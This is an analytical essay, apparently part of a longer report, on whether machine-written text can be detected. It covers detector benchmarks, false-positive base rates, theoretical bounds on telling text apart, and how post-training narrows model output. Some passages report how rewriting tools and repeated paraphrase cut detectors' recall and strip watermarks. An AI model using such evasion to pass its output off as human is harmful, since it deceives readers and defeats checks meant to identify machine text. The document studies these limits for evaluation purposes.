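*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compares three commercial detectors with RoBERTa, a free classifier trained on GPT-2's output. It uses 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, in six genres from restaurant reviews to novels. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The table gives the results when a score of at least 0.5 counts as a flag. Recall varies with the model that wrote the text.

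| Detector | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 97.3–98.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 97.1–99.8% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 62.7–97.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 98.2–99.5% |

RoBERTa's recall is meaningless because it flagged nearly everything. Originality.ai looks poor partly because 0.5 is a bad cut-off for it. When Jabarian and Imas chose the best cut-off for each detector in each genre, Originality.ai missed less than 5% of the machine texts in every category. But they chose those cut-offs using the same labelled passages that they then scored. This inflates every detector's results, and a teacher with only unlabelled essays couldn't choose cut-offs this way.

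Short texts are harder to classify. About 8% of the passages had fewer than 50 words, roughly the length of a social media post. Pangram's false-positive rate on these was mostly zero and reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews. It missed few machine-written passages apart from some news items. GPTZero also had few false positives but missed far more machine-written passages, and Originality.ai rejected some passages as too short. The samples are small, with 160 human passages in all, so the rate for one genre may depend on a few passages.

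Jabarian and Imas's main proposal is a method for choosing between detectors. Detectors' scores aren't comparable, since 0.7 from one company may mean something different from 0.7 from another. They suggest that an institution first decide what false-positive rate it will tolerate, which they call a policy cap. Suppose a university accepts 0.5% and has 1,000 essays from before ChatGPT. It sets each detector's cut-off so that no more than five of those essays score above it. It then tests each detector at that cut-off on machine-written essays and buys the one that catches the largest share.

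Pangram was the only detector that could keep its false-positive rate within a cap of 0.5% without losing much recall. Even with a cap of 0.01%, it missed only about 1% of the text from most models. However, 0.01% of 1,992 passages is a fifth of a passage, so a detector meets that cap on this sample only if it produces no false positives. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.1% would have about a one-in-seven chance of doing so.

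Other tests also show that the better products rarely flag human writing as machine-generated. Epoch AI found in mid-2026 that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero both classified all 200 human texts and every machine-written text correctly. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports no false positives from either product on 306 abstracts from 2013–15. Across the three tests, neither product flagged any of the 1,001 human texts, although the versions differed and this result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 0.3%.

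The texts trusted to be human-written all predate good language models, and most texts that old are public, so a detector may have trained on them. Better experiments can't entirely remove this difficulty.

### False accusations when machine text is rare

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low. Whether it is low enough depends on how much of the text comes from machines.

Take 10,000 texts, of which 1% are machine-written, and a detector with 97% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It correctly flags 97 of the 100 machine-written texts. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 human-written ones, which is 99 texts. More than half of the people it accuses are innocent. In general, if a share m of texts are machine-written, the share of flags that are correct is

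recall × m / (recall × m + false-positive rate × (1 − m))

The next table applies this to 10,000 texts, with recall at 97% throughout.

| Machine-written share | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 97 | 99 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 97 | 1 | 99% |
| 50% | 1% | 4,850 | 50 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 49% |

A detector can be quite good for homework if half the class is using ChatGPT, but useless for finding a rare machine-written novel among human ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a flag is strong evidence in most ordinary settings, but the last row of the table shows that even this rate is too high when only one text in 10,000 is machine-written. A false-positive rate measured on one kind of writing also may not hold for another. Pangram's 2024 report put Originality.ai's false-positive rate at 9.24%, while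 Jabarian and Imas put it at about 0.1% and Epoch AI put it at 4%. At 9.24%, the first row of the table would have 915 wrong flags.

The risk of falsely flagging a person grows with each of their texts that is tested. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero and Pangram both had low false-positive rates per essay but higher rates per applicant, because each applicant submits several essays. If each essay has a 0.5% chance of a false flag and an applicant submits six, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.995⁶, or about 3%, assuming independent errors.

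The same study found that counting "mixed" verdicts as accusations produced considerably more false positives. Doing this and also loosening the confidence requirement raised GPTZero's false positive rate per essay about tenfold. An admissions officer who treats "mixed" as "guilty" is therefore using a much worse detector than the one in the published tests.

Detectors also disagree more on real text than their benchmark scores suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero did not flag 108 of the first group and flagged 10 of the second. Nobody knows which detector was right. Both do well on text that is entirely human or entirely machine-written, so many of the disputed articles may have been a mixture. Alternatively, GPTZero may have missed them.

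Detectors this accurate remove one serious weakness in the argument that machine-generated text's lack of fluency can be relied on for safety. An accusation from one ordinary reader is almost no evidence that a text is machine-written, but a detector with 97% recall and a 0.01% false-positive rate is 9,700 times as likely to flag a machine-written text as a human one. One person with good software could therefore give others a sound reason to believe that a post is machine-written, provided the software performs that well on that kind of text.

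### Prose and ideas

Desai and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. One of the researchers, Bradley Emi, works for Pangram Labs, which also gave the team credits to use its software, so Pangram's excellent results should be treated with caution. However, the paper's main finding is that general-purpose models match Pangram at a fraction of the price. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram at its standard rate.

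They asked separately who wrote the prose and who came up with the ideas, meaning the claims, the events and their order. The prose and the ideas can each come from a person or a model, which gives four cases. The table shows how often each system was right.

| Ideas | Prose | Documents | Prose: Gemini 4 Carbon | Prose: Pangram 4.1 | Ideas: Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 11,689 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
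| Machine | Machine | 16,149 | 97.3% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Human | Machine | 8,539 | 81.3% | not scored | 98.0% |
| Machine | Human | 50 | 100% | 96.0% | 62.0% |

Carbon and Pangram both caught about 97% of the fully machine-written documents. Carbon's false-positive rate of 0.01% and Pangram's of zero are slightly better than the table's first row, but they come from only the 9,687 trusted English documents. Desai and colleagues had excluded 2,002 human documents that were not in English or that they suspected of machine translation or other contamination. Carbon flagged the prose of roughly 35 human documents, and all but one must have been among those excluded. Some of those flags may have been correct, but someone who runs a detector on messy web text or other languages shouldn't expect an error rate as low as one in 10,000.

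Newer text was also slightly harder to classify. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human-written, and other models flagged up to 5%. Some of these articles may have been machine-written.

Carbon did noticeably worse when a person had the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, detecting the model's involvement in 81% of these documents. This is partly because the benchmarks count any text that has passed through a model as machine prose, however light the edit. The lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of 2% of the words, or six words in a 300-word essay, and missing a change that small is hardly a failure. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues didn't score it on these documents.

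The last row, which covers stories that a model thought up and people retold in their own words, matters most for the claim about fluency. If detection depended on clumsy machine prose, it would fail on these stories. Carbon still flagged the ideas as a machine's in 62% of them. Claude Fable 5.2, tested on a smaller sample that included the same 50 stories, did so in 98%, and its false-positive rate for ideas was zero on 229 human documents.

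In one of these stories, about a lantern and a firefly, the lantern "never again mistook greatness with size". Fable 5.2 put the AI share of the prose at 10%, citing that phrase and other grammatical errors as signs of a person. It put the AI share of the ideas at 90%, citing the stock plot choices and the moral stated at the end. Both estimates were right. The argument from weak fluency predicts almost the reverse, because it treats imperfect English as a sign of a machine.

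Fifty short stories from a single dataset are weak evidence for a general claim. With 31 right out of 50, Carbon's true rate on such stories could be from about 48% to 74%, and Gemini 4 Argon, released a month earlier, recognised only 30%. Nobody has shown that the method would work as well on a business plan or a political argument. But the cues fit those other researchers had found. The models' explanations linked hedged assertions to machine prose, stated themes and morals to machine ideas, and precise factual and technical detail to human ideas.

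### Naming the source

If the cues are habits of particular models, a good detector should be able to identify which laboratory's model wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the right laboratory for 99.8% of texts from the three largest, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compared with 98% for Opus 5.5. For texts from the other eight laboratories, Fable 5.2 was right only 35% of the time.

Many of the cues are trivial. According to the detectors' explanations, GPT models use curly quotation marks and omit the comma before "and" in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks. These habits don't affect how well a sentence reads, and most readers wouldn't notice them.

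The detectors almost never identified the exact model if it was new. Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company instead. Three of the detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts from two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. Desai and colleagues think this is consistent with distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's output. A model trained on Claude's answers may pick up its dry wit as well as its knowledge. Anthropic has accused the developers of both models of distilling Claude.

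A detector that can't identify which laboratory's model produced a text may still recognize that the text is machine-generated. But the failure suggests that detectors recognize text from a few popular models very well and text from other models less well, so someone with a choice of models could use one that is harder to detect.

### Edited and rewritten text

Almost all the high scores come from text that nobody tried to disguise. When Epoch AI gave models a simple request, the three detectors together made three misses in 891 verdicts. When it had models imitate particular authors, Pangram missed 10% of the texts, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and each detector missed about a quarter of those imitations. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini, though the exact rate is uncertain with so few passages.

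Commercial rewriting tools, which are marketed as making machine text pass as human, can reduce detection much more. Results depend heavily on the tool and on whether the detector's maker has prepared for it. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer rewritten texts, whereas GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres. *one pager brief on pangram labs*, a post on LessWrong, cites an earlier test in which rewriting cut Binoculars' recall from 94% to 30% and that of an older Pangram model from 100% to 73%. A version of Pangram trained on rewritten text caught 94%.

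Karr and colleagues used a different tool on research abstracts, and both Pangram and GPTZero then missed at least 96% of the machine versions. Pangram had resisted an earlier tool in 2025, but it didn't resist this one a year later. The rewritten abstracts were about a quarter longer. The researchers didn't check whether the scientific meaning had changed, which would probably matter to a scientist who wants to publish the abstract but might not matter to a fraudster.

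Karr and colleagues also asked a Gemini model to improve the prose of human-written abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The instruction went beyond correcting grammar, so these figures probably overstate the risk for a student who only has a model fix commas. But they mean that a student who has a model polish an original essay may face a higher risk of punishment than one who has a model write the whole essay and then pays for a rewriting tool.

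Pangram also flagged 15% of the recent abstracts before anyone in the study had edited them. Since it flagged none of the older ones, most of these flags probably reflect real use of language models. The rate was 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry, perhaps because theologians used models more. Pangram also seems more sensitive to machine editing in theology, where it flagged 92% of the polished abstracts compared with 74% in chemistry, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

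In the University of Florida paper *Watching the detectors*, Patrick Traynor and colleagues call detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". Evidence from rewritten and polished text supports that view better than evidence from untouched text. Karr and colleagues recommend treating a flag as one piece of evidence, alongside drafts, revision history and the author's own explanation. That is sensible for a student who can be asked about an essay, but the operator of an anonymous propaganda account won't provide this other evidence.

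## What theory says about the limits of telling texts apart

Test results for detectors apply only to the detectors and texts tested. A better detector might catch what these miss, or a better model might produce text that no detector could catch. Theorists therefore ask how well the best possible judge could tell the texts apart, given perfect knowledge of how people and machines write. The answer depends on how much the two kinds of writing overlap and how much text the judge can read. Fluency helps the judge only if human and machine writing differ in it.

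### Overlap and the best possible judge

Suppose there were only three possible replies to "How are you?", and that people and a machine used them at these invented rates.

| Reply | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| "Fine." | 50% | 40% |
| "Good, thanks!" | 30% | 60% |
| "Meh." | 20% | 0% |

A judge who knows these rates and sees one reply should answer "machine" for "Good, thanks!" and "human" for the other two. This gives a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 30%, and no other rule achieves a larger difference between the two. That largest possible difference, 0.3 here, is the total variation distance (TV). It also equals half the sum of the differences between the columns:

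TV = ½ Σ |P_human(x) − P_machine(x)| = ½ (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.3

TV is 0 when people and the machine write every text with the same probability, and 1 when no text could come from both. If half the texts are machine-written, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, or 65% in this example. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that accuracy could be perfect only if the machine could never write anything a person might write. In this example, only a person could have replied "Meh.", but a person could also have written any of the machine's replies.

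Raising a detector's cut-off lowers both its recall and its false-positive rate. To rate a detector across all cut-offs, researchers plot recall against the false-positive rate and measure the area under the curve, known as AUROC. It equals the chance that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human-written one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

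AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula holds because, at any cut-off, recall can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV and can't exceed 100%. If this maximum recall is plotted against the false-positive rate, the area under the curve is the right-hand side of the formula.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Best accuracy, half machine-written | Highest recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
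| 0.1 | 0.595 | 55% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 75% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 95% | 91% |

A teacher who accepts one false accusation per hundred honest essays would miss about half of the machine-written ones, even with a detector whose AUROC is 0.875.

The same inequality gives a minimum for TV, because no detector's recall can exceed its false-positive rate by more than TV. In tests, the best detectors catch about 97% of untouched machine text with a false-positive rate near zero, so TV must have been at least about 0.97 for those texts. The theorem therefore does little to limit detection of such text today, though it would limit it more if TV fell.

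Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV falls as models improve, but acknowledge that this is very hard to check because there are too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each. They ran two small tests. In the first, they trained networks on artificial three-token sequences with known probabilities, and larger networks matched those probabilities more closely. In the second, they divided GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared the order in which the groups appeared in GPT-2's output and in web text. The estimated TV fell with each larger version of GPT-2.

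Five groups can't capture much of how people write. If "tapestry" and "carpet" were in the same group, for example, the test wouldn't detect that a model overuses "tapestry". Both tests also used models trained only to imitate, so the results give some support to the assumption for base models but very little for assistants.

Someone who wants to avoid detection can also deliberately lower TV. A watermark raises TV, but rewriting the text can remove much of the watermark. When Sadasivan and colleagues had another model repeatedly paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens, the detector's recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%.

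### How more text helps the judge

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound is too pessimistic when a judge has more than one text. For example, someone who suspects a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts.

Suppose people use a contraction in 50% of their posts and a machine does so in 60%, with no other difference between them. TV for a single post is 0.1. The best judge counts the posts with contractions and answers "machine" if the share is above about 55%. The table shows how often the best judge would be right if the machine's rate were 60% and if it were only 55%.

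| Posts read | Machine uses contractions in 60% | Machine uses contractions in 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 52.5% |
| 100 | 84% | 69% |
| 400 | 98% | 84% |
| 1,600 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Halving the difference means that the judge needs four times as many posts for the same accuracy. Chakraborty and colleagues give the general requirement for independent texts as

n proportional to (1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

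where δ is the TV for one text and ε is the AUROC that the judge wants. They also show that the TV between two collections of n texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. Any fixed difference is therefore detectable eventually, however small it is.

Their experiments show the same trend. As passages got longer, the AUROC of ready-made detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9. Giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. The second gain is suspiciously large, because if the scores for human and machine texts followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent text should have raised the AUROC only to about 0.81. Part of the gain may come from how the team built the pairs.

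Sentences in one essay aren't independent, because they share a topic and each follows from the last. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to this case and found that a judge needs more text than if the sentences were independent. Schnell adds that extra text can't make the best judge worse but doesn't always make it better. For example, if a machine's writing differed from a human's only in its opening greeting, nine more paragraphs wouldn't help.

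Mixing human-like writing into machine text also increases the amount of text needed to tell it from human text. In a proof in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025), the exponent that controls how fast errors shrink is multiplied by (1 − α)², where α is the human-like share. If half of the machine's text is human-like, the same guarantee requires four times as much text.

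So the bound and the reply are compatible. The bound limits what a judge can learn from a given amount of text, and the reply describes how that limit rises with more text. Who controls the amount of text therefore matters for the safety argument. A prolific bot account gives a judge plenty to read, but a single fraudulent email may contain 60 words. A propagandist can also spread 1,600 posts over 1,600 accounts, and a judge who doesn't know that the posts belong together can't combine the evidence.

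### Many kinds of human writer

Sadasivan's team and Chakraborty's both describe human writing with a single set of probabilities. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, call this "monolithic" picture unrealistic, though they apply this criticism only to the bound. Schnell objects that a mathematician proving a lemma and a schoolchild in an exam aren't sampling from the same source. A new prompt or model also changes the probabilities for machine text. Each TV value therefore describes only one comparison, such as a particular model's essays against those of a particular class.

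Chakraborty and colleagues think this variety helps the judge, because no model could easily match the whole range of human writing. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues the opposite. Among thousands of students, some may happen to write much like the model, and a teacher who has never seen their work can't tell who they are. Both could be right, since a model can fail to match the range of writing across a whole university and still write much like a few of its students.

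Garland turns this into a limit on detectors. If a share π of students write within a TV of δ of the model, any detector with recall β has an average false-positive rate of at least

π × (β − δ)

With invented values of 10% for π, 0.05 for δ and 80% for β, the false-positive rate is at least 7.5%. A university that tested one honest essay from each of 10,000 students would make about 750 false accusations. The limit is stricter if the university promises each student a false-positive rate of at most 1%. If the student whose writing is most similar to the model's is at a TV of 0.05 from it, recall can't exceed 6%. Better software wouldn't help, but the university could collect other evidence, such as drafts or earlier essays.

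The mathematics is sound, but nobody has measured π. Garland suggests it is 5–20% at diverse universities, partly because detectors in 2023 wrongly flagged 61.3% of essays by non-native English writers. But a bad detector can wrongly flag essays even when human and machine texts barely overlap, and Garland acknowledges elsewhere that a classifier's failure doesn't prove that the total variation distance (TV) is small.

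Schnell describes a follow-up to the 2023 test that further weakens the inference. When Weixin Liang's team had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the detectors' average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%. The original essays had apparently shared predictable wording with machine text, and ChatGPT's changes made them look more human. Schnell also cites a study by Jiang and colleagues of essays for an American graduate admissions test. Detectors built for those essays were almost perfect and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers.

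Garland's inequality also gives a maximum for π from measured error rates. If a detector had 97% recall and a 0.01% false-positive rate across all students, at most about one student in 9,000 could write within a TV of 0.05 of the model. This limit applies only to undisguised text. A model given one student's old essays to imitate could produce text much closer to her own writing.

### From prediction errors to divergence

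TV is easy to interpret but almost impossible to calculate for real text. Developers routinely measure a related quantity when they train a model. They score it by its average surprisal on text that people wrote, which they call its loss. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because even someone who knew the exact probability of every next word would often be surprised. This part is the entropy of the text. The rest comes from errors in the model's probabilities, and its name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

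D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

loss = entropy + D(p‖q)

Here p is the true probability that a person writes x, and q is the model's estimate. Suppose that after "Peanut butter and", people write "jelly" half the time and "honey" half the time, so the entropy is 1 bit. A model that assigns them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 has a loss of about 1.21 bits, so the divergence is 0.21 bits. Theorists usually use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so this divergence is 0.14 nats.

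*Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) connected this divergence, D, to detection. If tokens were independent, the chance that the best possible detector misses a machine text of n tokens, at a fixed false-positive rate, would shrink roughly as e^(−nD). Since the entropy of human text is fixed, a model with a lower loss has a lower divergence, and its text is harder to tell from human text.

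Divergence also limits TV. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) cites Pinsker's inequality:

TV ≤ √(D/2)

If tokens are independent and each has a divergence of 0.01 nats, a ten-token message has a total divergence of 0.1 nats. Its total variation distance (TV) is then at most 0.22, so even the best judge would be right no more than about 61% of the time.

These results support Sadasivan and colleagues' assumption for models that only imitate, because training that lowers the loss also reduces the difference a judge could use to tell the texts apart. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to whole passages. It argues that if a model roughly minimises the loss, no recurrent neural network (one that reads text one token at a time) of limited size can distinguish its output from its training text over a set number of tokens. A larger or more capable judge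 might still detect a difference.

A judge who has the model's probabilities can use another regularity. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that the average surprisal of a long text from a model must approach the average predicted by the model's probabilities. Only a vanishingly small fraction of all grammatical texts meets this condition. A long text that clearly fails it almost certainly didn't come from that model, but the judge needs the right model and settings to run the test. Binoculars compares similar quantities using substitute models.

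### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, used divergence to forecast how much computation it would take to build AI that could transform the economy. The central measure in their method, the Direct Approach, is k-performance, the average amount of a model's output that a judge needs to see to reliably tell it from an expert's. If a chess grandmaster needed to see 250 moves to tell a model from another grandmaster, the model's k-performance would be 250. Most games are shorter than that, so the model would probably play at about grandmaster level.

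For text, they begin with an ideal judge who knows the true probabilities for both sources.

1. The judge starts with even odds that a person or the model is writing.
2. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds by how much more likely that token was from one source than from the other.
3. The judge stops when either answer reaches a chosen confidence, such as 99%.

Confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. The log odds move towards the right answer by an average of D nats per token, where D is the divergence. The judge stops at the right answer 99% of the time and at the wrong one 1% of the time, so the average distance to cover is 0.98 × 4.6, or about 4.5 nats. The average number of tokens is therefore

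k ≈ 4.5 / D

If the divergence is 0.01 nats per token, the ideal judge needs about 450 tokens on average, roughly a page of prose, though the number varies widely between texts. The loss gives the divergence only for a judge reading human text. The divergence for machine text can differ, but the two values are similar when the sources are close.

People miss much of the evidence that an ideal judge would use. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this with a slowdown factor. A person with a slowdown factor of ten gets a tenth as much evidence from each token as the ideal judge. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, the ideal judge would need about 450 tokens and this person about 4,500. Halving the divergence to 0.005 nats doubles these figures to about 900 and 9,000.

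Epoch had no measurement of the slowdown factor, so its staff guessed, and the middle 70% of the distribution ran from about 10 to 289. The report proposes an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% confident, with rewards for speed and for judging their confidence well.

The last step connects divergence to the cost of training. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues had found in 2022 that a model's loss followed a simple formula:

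loss = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from training runs. As N and T grow, the second and third terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. If E is the entropy of text, the other two terms add up to the divergence. Anyone who knows the computing budget can then calculate the divergence and, from that, how many tokens a judge would need.

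If divergence on this curve were inversely proportional to computation raised to the power of 0.15 (an illustrative value), halving it would take about 100 times as much computation. On this account, each hundredfold increase in computation would double the length of text that a judge needs to tell the model's writing from a human's, but would never make the two perfectly indistinguishable.

### Where the Direct Approach could fail

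The calculation applies to a model trained only to predict what people would write. Post-training optimises assistants for other goals, so an assistant can become easier to recognise as it becomes more useful. The loss from the first stage of training is then a poor guide to how long a judge would need to recognise it.

Even a base model's output can differ from its predictions because of how the software picks words. Suppose a model's probabilities matched people's exactly, giving a divergence of zero, but at each step the software discarded the least likely tokens, which together made up 5% of the probability. A person would use one of the discarded tokens about once in 20. The chance that a person would avoid them for 90 tokens in a row is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%, so an ideal judge who saw such a run would be about 99% sure that the machine had written it, though a human reader would probably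 notice nothing.

Critics also dispute that E equals the entropy of text. One objection, raised in replies to the proposal, was that E is only the loss that one type of network would approach with one kind of training data. For example, a network that can read only the last few thousand words can't use anything earlier, so its floor might be higher than the true entropy. If E were even 0.01 nats too high, an estimated divergence of 0.01 would really be 0.02, and the ideal judge would need 225 tokens instead of 450. Further scaling would never remove the extra 0.01 nats, so the judge would never need more than 450 tokens.

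*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* is broadly favourable but questions the model of the human judge. The reviewer suspects that people sometimes misread which way the evidence points, as well as updating slowly, and experiments with readers support this. Someone who treats casual language as proof of a human writer won't correct that mistake by reading 4,500 tokens instead of 450, and may become more confident in it. The reviewer also notes that people who knew they were slow could learn to update faster, and practised readers do seem to need much less text than novices.

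The reviewer also objects that the formula assumes evidence arrives in small, steady amounts, so it would poorly describe how detectable short messages are when a model's mistakes are rare but obvious. Suppose a model wrote exactly like a person except for an unmistakable piece of nonsense once every 10,000 tokens on average. Only about 1% of its 100-token messages would contain any nonsense, and the other 99% would give a judge almost no evidence.

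Barnett and Besiroglu present their forecast as highly speculative. Their reasoning is more useful here for the relationships it establishes than for any particular number of tokens. For example, the smaller the divergence between machine and human text, the more text a judge needs to tell them apart.

### Recognisable but capable

Barnett and Besiroglu base their forecast on the principle that indistinguishability implies competence. If nobody can tell a model's software projects from an expert's, even by running the code, then the model can program at least as well as the expert. Any serious weakness would show up in the work, and a judge could use it to identify the model.

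The strength of this inference depends on the judge. A judge who reads quickly and can't tell a model's research paper from a scientist's has learned only that the model can write like a scientist. To learn whether the model can do science, the judge would also have to check the calculations and repeat the experiments.

The principle also implies that a good enough judge can tell an incompetent model from a person, but a model that can be told apart isn't necessarily incompetent. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a program that plays Go very well but is easy to distinguish from a human player. Its moves may be recognisable partly because they are better than a person's.

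Concluding from a system's odd writing that it can't be dangerous reverses the valid inference. For the same reason, the Direct Approach gives only an upper limit on the computation needed for a given ability. A model trained to succeed at a task, without having to resemble the people who do it, might need much less.

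## Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

The safety argument's last claim is that the gap will persist as models improve. For ordinary readers, most of it had disappeared by 2020. Software has since become much better at detecting it, because detectors have improved faster than models have become humanlike in their writing. Neither trend will necessarily continue. How humanlike a new model's writing is depends largely on what its developers train it to do, and anyone who retrains a model on the right examples can remove many of the signs that its text is machine-generated.

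### The GPT-3 size series

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, contains the best-known experiment on model size. The researchers took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from newser.com and had models of eight sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. For each model, about 80 people in the United States rated a mix of the model's articles and the real ones on a five-point scale, from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". The accuracy figures exclude "I don't know" answers.

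| Model's parameters | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% |
| 125 million | 76% |
| 350 million | 61% |
| 760 million | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% |
| 13 billion | 55% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 52% |

The bad model was a small one that wrote without seeing the title and picked its words more randomly. Readers were right about its articles 86% of the time, which indicates that they were paying attention. Accuracy clearly fell overall as the models got larger, though readers did better against the third-smallest model than the second-smallest. They did worse on the larger models' articles despite spending longer on them. On GPT-3's articles of about 500 words, accuracy was again 52%. Only 12% of the verdicts were right on its most convincing short article, which was about a split in the United Methodist Church.

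This trend may not hold for today's assistants. All eight models were base models, so the larger ones were simply better at imitating human text, which in theory makes their output harder for a judge to distinguish from it. Developers have since added a great deal of training that doesn't imitate people. Also, once readers' scores reach chance, they can't show whether the next model is even more humanlike, so measuring the remaining gap requires a better judge.

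### Why a better model need not sound more human

An ideal base model would reproduce the variety of people's writing as well as its grammar. If 50% of people asked for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, 30% to a thief and 20% to a sandwich, the model would give those answers in the same proportions.

Post-training changes the target. As *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, a model that maximises its reward ends up concentrating on the best-rated answers. If the river scores slightly higher than the thief, the way to get the highest average score is to say "river" every time. Developers usually prevent this extreme by subtracting a penalty for drifting from the original model. With β as the strength of the penalty, the best compromise is

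tuned probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β)

The next table applies this to the metaphors, with invented rewards.

| Metaphor | Reward | Original model | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 1 | 50% | 66% | 92% |
| Thief | 0.5 | 30% | 24% | 7% |
| Sandwich | 0 | 20% | 10% | 1% |

A stronger penalty keeps more variety, but it also keeps the model closer to its old faults, so developers can't raise β freely.

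Post-training can narrow a model's range of metaphors even when nobody thinks the river is the better one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that raters tend to favour answers that were already likely under the base model, even among equally correct answers. If this preference adds a bonus to an answer's rating proportional to the logarithm of its original probability, post-training raises every probability to some power greater than one and rescales the results. With a power of two, the river's share rises from 50% to 66%.

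Each of these answers is fluent, and a user who asks for one metaphor has no reason to complain. Someone who reads a thousand of them will notice that river metaphors keep recurring. The tuned model pleases the user more but writes less like people in general, so a model can become easier to recognise as it becomes more capable.

### Where the variety goes

Post-training has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy example answers. In preference optimisation, developers show it pairs of answers and make the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and gets rewards, often from a program that checks whether they are correct.

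Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity through the training stages of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developer publishes a copy of the model after each stage. They generated 16 answers to every prompt across 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

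| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Ordinary assistant | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The reward formula therefore explains only part of the narrowing in this family. Applying reinforcement learning straight to the base model reduced diversity very little, while training it to copy examples reduced diversity a lot. The reasoning model learned from more than two million answers written by just two other models, while the assistant's examples came from a wider range of sources. The two models aren't fully comparable, because the assistant began as a partly trained copy of the reasoning model.

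Part of the drop in variety came from models giving fewer wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following exact instructions.

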